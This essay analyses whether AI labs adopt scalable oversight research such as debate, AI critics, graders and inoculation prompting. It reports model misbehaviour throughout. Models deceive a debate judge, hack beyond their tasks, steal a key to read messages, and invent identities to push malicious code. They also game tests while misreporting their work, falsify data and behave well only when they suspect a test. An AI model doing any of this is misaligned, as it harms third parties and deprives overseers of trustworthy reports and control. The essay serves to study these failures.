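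Without a critic, the model soon learned to deceive the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or an opponent. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate raised peak accuracy by about two points and closed about 45% of the gap. The stability probably matters more than the two points, because a lab without correct answers would not know when to stop training.

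This success took a lot of adjustment. In early trials, the critic won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, which convinced the judge. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, even though some errors take longer to explain. They also had to train more slowly, and debate needed more steps to reach its best result. They now think a critic will learn to fool its judge unless something restrains it.

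A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) on a smaller model, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, went less well. The model's answers became more accurate, but its critic learned to win with spurious objections. The DeepMind researchers suspect that the mathematics was too easy. The model could already solve most of the problems, so Wells and colleagues had limited how long it could reason, which made it artificially weak. If they are right, the poor result came from fitting the experiment to a small model and an easy dataset, and it would be a mistake to expect the same in frontier training. But other differences between the experiments could also explain the poor result.

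Gemini 2.5 Flash was already well behind the frontier when the DeepMind paper appeared in August 2026. Even so, the experiment makes it more likely that debate can work in large-scale training, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

### AI judges as stand-ins for people

Most of these studies also use a weaker AI judge in place of a human one, because people are slow and expensive. This substitution has little to do with the size of the model in training. Carro and colleagues tested whether AI and human judges behave alike. They had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the safety of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They recruited 507 people as judges across five experiments and also used several AI models.

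Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who each judged one debate alone. Advice from a single AI, which might be arguing for the wrong answer, made no significant difference. Results were less consistent for the AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

The starting points explain part of the difference. Carro and colleagues chose topics on which about half of the people would begin with a false belief, so debate had many errors to correct. The AI judges already knew most of the answers, so debate had fewer errors to correct and more right answers it could overturn. And 57.6% is only a little better than guessing between two answers. When Carro and colleagues asked people about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered, the improvement was smaller and not statistically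 significant.

A lab can't safely infer from AI judges how debate would work with human raters. If it tests a protocol on a small AI judge and sees no benefit, it might reject a protocol that would have helped people. If it sees a benefit, as DeepMind did, it still has to find out whether people would catch the same errors, or would be as convinced by a long, confident critique as the AI judge was.

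## Does the research reach production training?

Parts of scalable oversight research have probably reached production training, but nobody has documented a lab training a released model with a whole protocol such as debate. Labs have disclosed using AI judges to apply written principles to their models' answers, and AI tools to look for flaws in training tasks. Both practices resemble proposals from oversight research, though labs also had commercial reasons to try them. The best-documented case of adoption is inoculation prompting, a safety technique that takes far fewer resources than debate. Anthropic was using it on a frontier model within four months of the first papers about it.

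### What the "no documented case" claim covers

In October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there was "no documented case" of frontier labs using scalable oversight protocols in production. The claim appears in a summary of earlier work, and the paper's main proposal is that auditors test whether lab staff understand the AI-written work they approve. The three did not describe a search of lab publications alongside the claim, so it is better read as the impression of informed outsiders than as a research finding.

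The only experiments they cite to show the field's progress are Kenton and colleagues' 2024 tests of debate and similar methods, so they were presumably thinking of whole protocols. A lab could have adopted a component or an idea without contradicting their claim.

Labs also keep most of their training methods to themselves. Anthropic removed commercially sensitive passages from its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes training only in general terms. In a discussion of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, one participant pointed out that no lab publishes most of its work on making language models more capable. If debate made a lab's models better, the lab might well treat it as part of that work.

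A lab's silence about using a method is stronger evidence that it doesn't use it if the lab would be likely to disclose it. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular lab trains its released models with debate. If a lab that did this would disclose it half the time, hearing nothing should lower the estimate to about 11%. If it would disclose it only one time in ten, the estimate should fall only slightly, to about 18%.

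A Google DeepMind paper suggests that the company had not already been training Gemini through debate. In August 2026, its researchers presented *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* as, to their knowledge, the first demonstration that fully training a highly capable model through debate reduces reward hacking. They probably would not have written that if their colleagues had already been training Gemini this way. No comparable paper exists for OpenAI or Anthropic, but Leike's account of how little progress Anthropic had made on fuzzy tasks suggests that scalable oversight research had not reached its production training either.

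### Training from a written constitution

Anthropic's use of a constitution is the strongest candidate for a counterexample. Anthropic published the original method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. It has two stages. In the first, a model answers a request, criticises its answer against a written principle and rewrites it. The model is then trained on the rewritten answers. In the second, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that better fits the principles. Those choices are used to train a preference model, which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. People write the principles, but they no longer have to label which answers are harmful.

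Anthropic used this method for early versions of Claude and still uses parts of it. In January 2026, the company wrote that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Anthropic also changed the training of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to specify the model's character more explicitly, with traits similar to those in the constitution. After Claude 4, it revised its safety training because tests during training had found several problems, including blackmail in fictional scenarios and greater vulnerability to jailbreaks. The current training therefore differs from the 2022 method, and outsiders can't tell how much of the reward still comes from AI comparisons.

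Whether this refutes the "no documented case" claim depends on whether Constitutional AI is a scalable oversight protocol. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" presents the method as a way to scale supervision. But people can usually tell without help whether an answer is harmful, so the method mostly reduced the human effort oversight takes and did little to make the overseers more competent. It also gives the judge no help when the model being trained knows more than the judge does. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the model soon learned to deceive an AI judge working alone. Constitutional training is a component of scalable oversight in production, but it does not solve this harder problem.

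### AI critics and graders

OpenAI came close to adopting AI-written critiques in 2024. It trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. People who reviewed code with CriticGPT's help did better than unassisted reviewers 60% of the time. OpenAI wrote that it was beginning to integrate similar models into its RLHF labeling process. That would mean adopting one component of the research, which clearly grew out of critique experiments that Saunders and colleagues had run at OpenAI two years earlier. But OpenAI was describing a plan, and Leike, who had worked on both projects, had left the month before.

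AI reviewers have since become common inside labs. Anthropic lists AI-assisted review of code changes among its safeguards for Mythos Preview. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who said staff had little choice but to have a second copy of GPT-6 Astra read the code the first had written, although people had still been reading the code a generation or so earlier. These reviewers do what CriticGPT was built to do, but they check a finished model's work and don't supply its training signal, so their use doesn't count as adoption under the definition used here.

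Labs do use graders to supply the training signal. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its safety training since GPT-4 had used "rule-based rewards", which check responses against simple criteria, such as whether a refusal includes an apology or lectures the user. Some labs also use generative reward models, which write out a judgement before giving a score. In 2025 journalists reported that OpenAI had trained models on hard-to-check tasks with a grader that could consult other sources, but they gave few technical details.

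A grader with more computing time and better information than the model it grades is close to what oversight researchers have proposed, so it counts as a component of scalable oversight. But labs also wanted graders to save money, so the use of graders is weak evidence that the research influenced the labs.

OpenAI's prover-verifier training, also from 2024, was a promising experiment with no visible use in production. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other*, a stronger GPT-4 model wrote solutions and a much weaker one checked them. The stronger model alternated between a helpful role, rewarded for correct solutions that the checker accepted, and a sneaky role, rewarded for wrong solutions that fooled the checker. The aim was to teach the stronger model to write solutions that a weaker checker, and ultimately a person, could follow. OpenAI may have used the method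 or the insight behind it in later models, but it has not been forthcoming about either.

### AI checks on training tasks

A less well-known practice at Anthropic may be closer to the purpose of scalable oversight than any of these. A frontier model trains on a very large number of reinforcement learning environments, each combining tasks with a way to score them. If the scoring is faulty, the model learns to cheat. People can't inspect all the environments closely, so Anthropic built tools, some with AI assistance, that alert researchers when a prompt and its reward don't seem to match.

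It also gave Claude Opus 4.5 the full training codebase for Opus 4.6 and asked it to rate how strongly each environment might encourage a model to seek power. Every environment scored 18 or lower on a scale from 0 to 100, except for a few where the grader failed to run.

Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked environments and found and fixed many problems, including possible reward hacks. It missed others, so the model trained on some faulty environments. Anthropic had not measured how effective the process was.

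In the power-seeking check, an older model helped people supervise the training of a newer one, using more material than the people could have read. This is an idea from scalable oversight, and arguably a component of it. Anthropic doesn't say whether the check came from its oversight researchers or from engineers frustrated by broken training environments.

| Case | What the lab has disclosed | Degree of adoption |
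|---|---|---|
| Constitution with AI feedback | Claude ranks answers and writes training data | Component |
| CriticGPT | OpenAI planned to give similar critics to raters | Component, if the plan went ahead |
| AI code review | AI checks code inside labs | None, because it supplies no training signal |
| Rule-based and rubric graders | AI scores answers during training | Component, perhaps invented independently |
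| Prover-verifier training | A research experiment | None known |
| Checks on training tasks | AI looks for flawed or risky environments | Idea, perhaps a component |
| Debate | A research experiment at Google DeepMind | None known |

The table supports premise 2 of the sceptics' case if "adopt" means training with debate or another protocol designed for judges weaker than the model. The premise is false if using components of such protocols also counts as adoption. Sceptics can still argue that labs would have built these components anyway, and they are probably right about graders.

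### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is a better case for studying how research reaches production training, because its history is public. Like weak-to-strong supervision, it is meant to limit the damage from a flawed training signal. It isn't scalable oversight in the narrow sense, since it doesn't improve the judge.

The technique is to tell the model, during training only, to do what you don't want it to learn. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model only on programming answers that cheated by passing one visible test and failing others. They added an instruction to each training prompt saying that the code should work only on the provided test. When they later removed the instruction, the model cheated less than one trained on the same answers without it. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also solved more problems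 correctly than it had before training.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) gave a simpler demonstration in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the model answered in English but often kept the capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general habits.

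The two teams worked in parallel. Wichers and colleagues came from the Anthropic Fellows programme, the MATS fellowship, Redwood Research, Constellation and Anthropic, which describes the work as part of its fellows programme. Tan and colleagues came from University College London, the Center on Long-Term Risk, McGill University and UK AISI. When the teams discovered they were testing the same idea, Tan suggested the name. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inoculation prompting* (2025) lists a third paper, on a related method called recontextualization. Two of that paper's authors also worked with Wichers.

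Both teams published in October 2025. In a study later that year, Anthropic applied the technique to reward hacking in its production reinforcement learning environments. By February 2026, Anthropic had reported using the technique for Opus 4.6 in its "highest-risk settings", and in April it described the technique as a backup mitigation for Mythos Preview. The delay between publication and use was at most four months, and may have been shorter because Anthropic employees had advised the fellows and knew about the results before publication.

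Several features made the technique easy to adopt. Tan and colleagues point out that it needs no extra data, no new training objective and no access to the model's internals. An engineer only has to edit prompts, and Wichers and colleagues released their code. They also found a way to screen candidate instructions before paying for a training run. The more strongly an instruction made the original model misbehave, the better it tended to work, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases they tested. Adding the instruction to data that contained no bad behaviour did not significantly harm task performance, so a lab doesn't have to find every bad example first. Adding it to such data did, however, make one of two models worse at following instructions.

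The evidence was limited in some ways. Wichers and colleagues used small models and tested the method only when training on example answers, not in reinforcement learning. The method was also sensitive to wording. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" in the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made it much less effective. Its effect sometimes seemed to weaken as training went on, which matters for a lab that trains for much longer. Anthropic could still try it because a failed trial would have wasted few resources.

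Researchers outside Anthropic have since found problems with the technique. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues showed in *Don’t Inoculate Everything* that it can leave backdoors, where prompts that do not ask for the bad behaviour trigger it anyway, and can weaken traits the developer wants to keep. They proposed mixing in clean examples. Africa and Holmes (2026) found in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* that a user could bring the behaviour back by typing the training instruction. In their main tests of the improved version, typing it made 12–32% of answers misaligned. When they replaced the instruction with a specially trained new token and deleted that token before use, the rate was at most 8%. Their fix failed for sycophancy and harassment.

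Africa, now at Resolution, was also on Tan's team, so some of the people who helped invent the technique are now repairing it from outside the lab that uses it. These repairs may be more useful to Anthropic than the outside team's original discovery. Anthropic's own fellows were testing the same idea, so the company would have had inoculation prompting at about the same time without Tan and colleagues, who probably had little counterfactual effect on its first use there. Their experiments may still have given Anthropic more confidence in the technique, because they showed that it could stop narrow bad training from making a model misbehave more broadly, and Anthropic uses it for much the same purpose.

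Inoculation prompting does not solve the problem that scalable oversight is meant to solve. The developer has to name the bad behaviour in the instruction, which is impossible if nobody can recognise the model's mistakes.

### How research gets into labs

Every candidate in the table was developed or tested inside a lab, partly because labs do a lot of this research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared safety and reliability papers from five companies and six universities, and found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and pre-deployment testing. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* identified three areas, none of them scalable oversight, in which companies publish little and have weak incentives to do more: deliberately misaligned models for study, safety among multiple AI systems, and safety by design.

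Lab researchers can also test a method on production infrastructure. Anthropic tested its weak-to-strong method this way on Claude Sonnet 4, and it made no difference. An outside team has to persuade somebody inside a lab to run the same kind of test. Even lab researchers, though, may not get the computing power they need from management, and their results may go unused.

Publication is the easiest way for an idea to reach a lab. Anil and colleagues at the University of Toronto introduced the prover-verifier game in a 2021 paper, and OpenAI tried it on GPT-4 models three years later. Debate began at OpenAI and is now a major project at Google DeepMind. A lab may need only a paper to adopt a technique as simple as inoculation prompting.

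Shared code helps less with complicated methods. Google DeepMind trained its debaters with a proprietary algorithm and dataset, so it would have had to extensively rewrite an outside team's debate code. Such code is more useful as a precise description of what the researchers did, or as a way for a lab to repeat their small experiment before spending money on a large one.

Joint papers and fellowships put outside researchers in touch with people who understand how a lab trains its models. For the Wichers paper, fellows and independent researchers ran the experiments, and employees of Anthropic and Redwood advised them. Someone at Anthropic therefore already understood the method's weaknesses when the company considered using it.

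Hiring can move a whole research agenda from one lab to another, because experienced people know the unpublished details that make a method work. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner both worked on OpenAI's original weak-to-strong paper and later joined Anthropic, which then tested weak-to-strong methods on Claude. The result was disappointing, but the work had continued after the team that started it was gone.

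For outside researchers, the choice of method may matter as much as the route into production. An outside group has a fair chance of influencing production training if its method fits into an existing pipeline, and a much smaller chance if the method requires a new one.

### Why labs leave methods unused

Debate training takes a lot of compute because the model has to learn two jobs. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the model learned to solve problems in only about half of each training batch and to criticise solutions in the other half. To keep training stable, the researchers also had to cut the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter of its usual value. A lab that wanted as much practice at solving problems would have to roughly double the batch, and the model would still learn less from each step. Further rounds of argument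 helped when the judge was weaker, but they add more text to generate and judge.

The engineering is also difficult. A production team would have to constrain the critic, as Google DeepMind did with its word limit, while training the same model to write code, answer medical questions and refuse dangerous requests. If something went wrong, it would be hard to tell whether debate was the cause.

Debate improved peak accuracy by only about two percentage points, and that was on mathematics, where a lab wouldn't use it. The researchers say that a developer with correct answers would train on them directly. Debate is meant for tasks that have no correct answers to train on, such as open-ended research and summaries of very long documents. Without correct answers, there is also no simple way to show an engineering manager that the method worked. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly concludes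 from the published evidence that support for debate is mostly theoretical, that rewarding individual reasoning steps works best where each step has a checkable answer, and that it is too early to rank these methods for agents in production.

The lack of a measurable benefit is probably the most serious obstacle, because labs act on faults they can measure, as Anthropic did after Claude 4. Nobody has a comparable test for subtle errors in work that people can't judge. A lab could partly make up for this by keeping correct answers out of training and using them only to measure the result, as Google DeepMind did. It could also pay experts to examine a small sample of open-ended work thoroughly. Both would show whether a method works on tasks somewhat like those that people can't judge.

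Secrecy makes all of this worse for outside researchers, who don't know which graders a lab uses, how much computing power it could spare, or which methods it has already tried and rejected. They may spend a year improving on a baseline that the lab abandoned long ago. Anthropic's report of its failure on Sonnet 4 was useful for this reason, but a lab has little to gain from publishing such results.

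### Will only cautious labs adopt safety methods?

Uneven adoption could make even successful research harmful. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that cautious labs will voluntarily adopt new safety measures that slow them down, while reckless labs will ignore those measures. The reckless labs then attract more investment and use their better models to speed up their own research, so a small lead grows. In the essay's worst scenario, strong safety research combined with weak regulation leaves the most reckless lab in front. With less safety research, cautious labs would have fewer measures to adopt and might keep up.

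The essay's author thinks the weakest premise may be that safety slows labs down, and lists several ways the argument could fail. Every lab might adopt at least some of the research, making even the worst lab safer. Careless labs might have failures that force them to retrain their models. Businesses might prefer to buy from safer labs. The author doubts these effects would be enough, because a dangerous model might hide its faults until it is too late, and the faults that worry businesses may have little to do with catastrophe.

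RLHF is the best example of a safety method that spread. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* argues that competition forces the major labs to use RLHF and AI feedback, whatever they think about alignment. AE Studio does alignment research itself, so it has an interest in making this argument, and most of its other examples are research results that no lab is known to use. But it is right about RLHF, which made models much better at following instructions and so became standard even at labs that cared little about its original purpose.

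The essay's mechanism applies to an oversight method only if the method is expensive enough to slow a lab down and a cautious lab uses it anyway. No documented case meets both conditions. AI feedback saves money, inoculation prompting costs very little, and no lab is known to have trained its released models with debate. The worry applies better to lengthy testing before release, the essay's main example. It would become more relevant to oversight research if a cautious lab began using debate, despite the expense, to guard against errors it couldn't measure.

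Methods that are easy to adopt can still spread unevenly. Africa and Holmes name two production models trained with inoculation prompting, both from Anthropic. Other labs could be using it without saying so, since anyone can copy a line of text from a published paper. If they aren't, difficulty is unlikely to be the reason. They may have other ways to deal with reward hacking, or nobody on their training teams may have taken an interest.

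## Would improving techniques already in use do more good?

Improving the techniques that labs already use brings faster and more measurable benefits than most scalable oversight research, but labs already pay many people to do it. The benefits can be large. In one test in OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's previous model tried to get around warnings in 64% of runs, while Astra did so in 19%. The advantage shrinks on tasks that are hard to check, where improving existing training mostly means building a better grader, which is a scalable oversight problem.

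### The argument for redirecting effort

Sceptics' alternatives include better reward models for RLHF, clearer written specifications such as Anthropic's constitution, honesty training and fixes for reward hacking. These address faults that exist now, so a researcher can reproduce a fault, change the training data and measure the fault again. Researchers who study debate to prepare for models more capable than any judge have to use stand-ins for both the models and the judges.

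A fix can also reach users with the next model, which may come soon. OpenAI released Astra less than two months after GPT-5.6 Sol.

Labs are much more likely to adopt improvements to techniques they already use, so even a modest fix can have a higher expected value than an ambitious method. Suppose a fix for reward hacking is worth 10 units and has a 50% chance of getting into the next model. Its expected value is 5 units. A debate method worth 100 units with a 2% chance of adoption has an expected value of only 2 units.

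### Misbehaviour in released models

Labs still have plenty to fix. In August 2026, UK AISI reported on a hacking test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations.

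Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe, so such behaviour seems rare. The models in all these tests ran without the usual safeguards against hacking.

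Less dramatic faults turn up in ordinary work. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that users could interrupt it partway through. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed, and the model described its work as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. On some sets of very hard tasks, Greenblatt saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time, though by then he was using models more often for the kinds of task where cheating is likely.

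Astra has similar faults. In a simulation of coding work at OpenAI, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. It took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without authorisation. UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, it attacked targets outside the challenge. For example, it invented identities to persuade the developers of an open-source project to accept malicious code. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, the number fell to 2 of 500.

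Training causes some of this misbehaviour. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, cheating on tasks increased more during post-training than any other kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic traced at least part of the increase to specific training data. A lab that knows which data causes a fault can change that data without a new oversight method.

### Improvements from one model to the next

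OpenAI's comparison of its two models is good evidence that ordinary training can reduce misbehaviour quickly. These are some of its results:

| What the test measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking an off-limits system during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Unintended outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
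| Serious misbehaviour in simulated coding work at OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI built the test with warnings after it finished training Astra, so it could not have trained the model on that test. The off-limits systems in the hacking test were honeypots, targets that testers plant to tempt a model. OpenAI says it did not create training tasks to match them, although it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere in training. Astra seems to have applied what it learned to new situations.

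The comparison doesn't show which changes helped. OpenAI credits improvements throughout training, from the choice of pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. But Astra is also a more capable model, and some of the gains may have come from that or from changes OpenAI made for other reasons.

Improvements can also take very little effort. OpenAI gives its office agents a policy on when to ask the user for permission, such as before making a purchase. With this policy in its instructions, Sol's rate of unintended outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% without retraining. Astra's rate under the same policy was 3.0%, so the new model's advantage is smaller in the setting users get.

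Anthropic's models have improved in similar ways. In one evaluation, models summarised a coding session in which tests had failed and features were missing. According to a blog post by Digital Applied (2026) about Anthropic's system card, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 invented facts and flattered users much less than Sonnet 4.6 did.

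But the remaining faults may be harder to catch. Mythos 5 wrote dishonest summaries only 6.0% of the time, but it was more likely to describe a real bug as a design decision than to flag it. A reader who doesn't know about the bug could easily accept that explanation.

### Deliberative alignment and the problem of recognised tests

The most striking result for an improved training technique comes from deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written rules before it acts. OpenAI first gives a model the rules along with a request and has it write out its reasoning and answer. OpenAI then trains the model on that reasoning and answer without the rules in the prompt, so the model learns to recall them. In a second stage, another model that has the rules scores the answers, and reinforcement learning favours those with high scores.

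OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried this on two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reduce covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information from the user. *AI Safety Research Highlights of 2025* (2025), a review by the US policy group ARI, reports a roughly thirtyfold reduction. But the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and may have behaved well for that reason.

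The models' ability to recognize tests probably can't explain the whole result. If training had only taught them to behave well when they noticed a test, a drop in covert actions from 15% to 0.5% would mean they had noticed about 97% of the tests in which they would otherwise have misbehaved.

But even partial recognition could make the technique look much better than it is. If the models recognized 80% of the tests as tests and behaved perfectly in those, all the remaining covert actions occurred in the other 20%. The rate in those tests, and presumably in real use, would be 2.5%. Training would have reduced covert actions sixfold instead of thirtyfold, which would still be a large improvement.

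The problem has grown since then. In Apollo's tests on a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. However, in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how long Astra was allowed to think, its reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

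OpenAI tried to account for this in its simulation of coding work by excluding every case in which either model mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI also relied on the models' written reasoning to identify misbehaviour, and it found that Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information than Sol's. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

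Anthropic examines a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. Forum user cheema (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that awareness of a test appeared to influence Claude Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic said little about how this changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to discount its good results.

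Labs can also mislead themselves by training on situations that resemble their tests. Anthropic found that this reduced the misbehaviour it was measuring but made no difference in separate automated audits. It considered such training risky because the training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in tests after Anthropic had trained it on similar scenarios, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than later models. A commenter on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* wanted outsiders to confirm that Anthropic was no longer doing anything like this.

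These problems weaken the claim that existing techniques bring measurable benefits, but they don't refute it. Oversight researchers have a partial advantage here because, when they test debate on questions with known answers, they can check whether the judge reached the right verdict. A model that suspects it is being tested can't change which verdict is right.

### Labs already pay for this work

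A safety researcher who moves into improving RLHF joins a crowded field. Arb Research roughly estimates that over 500 people work on post-training at labs, while probably only 30 to 90 work on scalable oversight. Labs may soon make the same improvements without the researcher's help.

Greenblatt made this argument about the faults he found in Claude. These faults make models less useful to customers, so he thought safety researchers would struggle to find work on them that a lab's capabilities teams wouldn't do later. Fixing them would also make AI companies more successful, which he considered harmful because it speeds up AI progress. He advised safety researchers to work on the tasks hardest to check, such as conceptual research, and to leave most faults in software engineering to the companies.

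He also suggested persuading companies to move some of their effort from making models more capable to making them less sloppy. This could do more than adding researchers from outside. If a lab with 500 people in post-training moved 5% of their time to this work, that would equal 25 full-time researchers who already know its systems.

But Greenblatt was unsure that companies would act even in their own commercial interest, so an outsider could still make a difference by finding the cause of a fault that a lab has misunderstood.

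A commenter on Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for research proposals also ranked this kind of work fairly low. They wanted more research on training models with amplified oversight and were less excited about "improved variants of RLHF / Constitutional AI". The commenter was probably Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, because they describe MONA, the method that rewards each step for its expected long-run benefit, as their team's work, and Shah's forum profile lists a post about it.

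The commenter didn't explain the low ranking of RLHF variants. Crowding is a more likely reason than poor performance. Another participant noted that a large part of academia already works on RLHF to make models more useful, and the commenter wrote that labs had no need for MONA while RLHF and similar methods gave good enough alignment. If the commenter was Shah, he also had a stake in the question, since his team works on debate.

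### Access to the training pipeline

Outside researchers face a further difficulty, because they can't see or change the process they want to improve. Shah told Wiblin in their interview that building a model like Gemini means satisfying perhaps 100 requirements at once, such as following instructions, running fast and speaking many languages. A change that makes the model safer can unexpectedly affect any of these. Outsiders can't test for these effects, so they can't show a lab that their improvement is safe to adopt.

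Google DeepMind can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time, though it has ideas for many more. Shah advised outsiders to treat labs as apathetic, although he thinks they do care about safety. An outsider should set out exactly what the lab needs to do and why doing it won't interfere with anything else.

The outside research that Shah found most useful was Redwood Research's work on AI control, which did not adjust a training technique. It distinguishes between models a developer can trust and models it can't, and uses the distinction to test monitoring systems. Google DeepMind had always planned to monitor its models, but Redwood gave it a better way to evaluate the monitoring. An outside researcher may have more influence through a useful concept like this than through a slightly better version of RLHF.

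Lack of access also hinders oversight research. The commenter under Open Philanthropy's call acknowledged that training with amplified oversight needs near-frontier models, a lot of computing power and complex software, so labs are much better placed to do it. The commenter still wanted academics to try, because there are so many more of them. The same reasoning would support outside work on RLHF. Outsiders can already test fixes for known faults on open models, as Chen and colleagues did in August 2026.

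Oversight researchers inside labs, who probably account for more than half the spending, have a reason to switch to improving techniques already in use, because they have the access to do it. Shah said his safety team increasingly needed people who would implement obvious improvements, and had less need for people who wanted to find the ideal method and write a paper about it. A skilled engineer on a debate project might do more good by getting an existing safety measure into Gemini. This wouldn't be true of every researcher, because the two kinds of work require different skills, and a lab that can make only a few changes at a time will eventually run out of room for more.

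### Errors in the grader

Many existing techniques can only be as good as the grader that scores the model's work. In RLHF, the reward model learns from human raters and picks up their mistakes. In deliberative alignment, clearer rules won't help if the model that applies them can't detect when an answer breaks them.

Honesty training can have the same weakness. ARI describes an early OpenAI method called confessions, which trains models to report their own bad behaviour. A grader has to decide whether a confession is complete. If the model has made an error that the grader can't find, a confession that leaves it out could score as well as one that includes it.

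Labs were already using inoculation prompting and training models to have a good character, but Greenblatt observed that these techniques had not removed the faults he blamed on poor grading. He tried to work around these faults with prompts and AI reviewers tailored to each one, which fixed about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one. He also noticed that reviewers were worse at judging a project if the agents doing it had already used regular reviews to decide what to work on, which in effect taught the agents what satisfies a reviewer.

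Some improvements don't need graders during training. For example, Anthropic trained Claude on documents about its constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably. Claude then behaved better even in situations very unlike the training material, and high-quality documents and stories together cut one kind of misbehaviour by more than two-thirds. Anthropic still had to measure the result, but it could do so using situations that people can judge.

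This is the most promising kind of alternative to oversight research because a flawed reward signal can't distort it directly, but it may not be enough for hard tasks. Even if a model aims to do good research, later training with a poor grader could teach it to write reports that only look convincing.

### Is it a real choice?

Many projects are both oversight research and improvements to existing training. RLHF needs a reward signal, and a better way of producing one can replace the old one without changing the rest of the pipeline. When Google DeepMind trained a model through debate, the main change was that a critic helped the judge decide on the reward. A participant in the discussion of Open Philanthropy's call thought people should drop the term "scalable oversight" because they use it in conflicting ways. The participant preferred "recursive techniques for reward generation", which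 describes the research as a way to produce the signal RLHF needs.

| Project | Improves current training? | Oversight research? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing harmful material from pretraining data | Yes | No |
| Clarifying when an agent must ask for permission | Yes | No |
| Repairing a coding task whose tests are easy to cheat | Yes | No |
| Training AI critics to help raters find errors | Yes | Yes |
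| Building better graders for research reports | Yes | Yes |
| Proving what debate rewards under perfect play | No | Yes |
| Testing debate with judges far weaker than any lab would use today | No | Yes |

The projects in the middle of the table overlap with work on better RLHF, so a sceptic can't call that work the alternative that oversight researchers are neglecting. But the overlap also makes these projects easier for labs to justify commercially. The participant who suspected that labs would find methods like MONA by themselves suspected the same of debate, if it improved the average quality of feedback. He was more interested in using debate against subtle reward hacking that standard tests of feedback quality miss.

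Greenblatt similarly thought companies might develop methods like scalable oversight for tasks where people mostly agree on what counts as good work. He expected these methods to help with some safety research but fall far short of what people need before they can leave the hardest research to AI. A critic that finds bugs in ordinary code is therefore a weak choice of project for a safety researcher, even though it counts as both kinds of work. A grader for conceptual research, where experts often disagree, is a better choice because labs have less reason to build it and current training works poorly without it.

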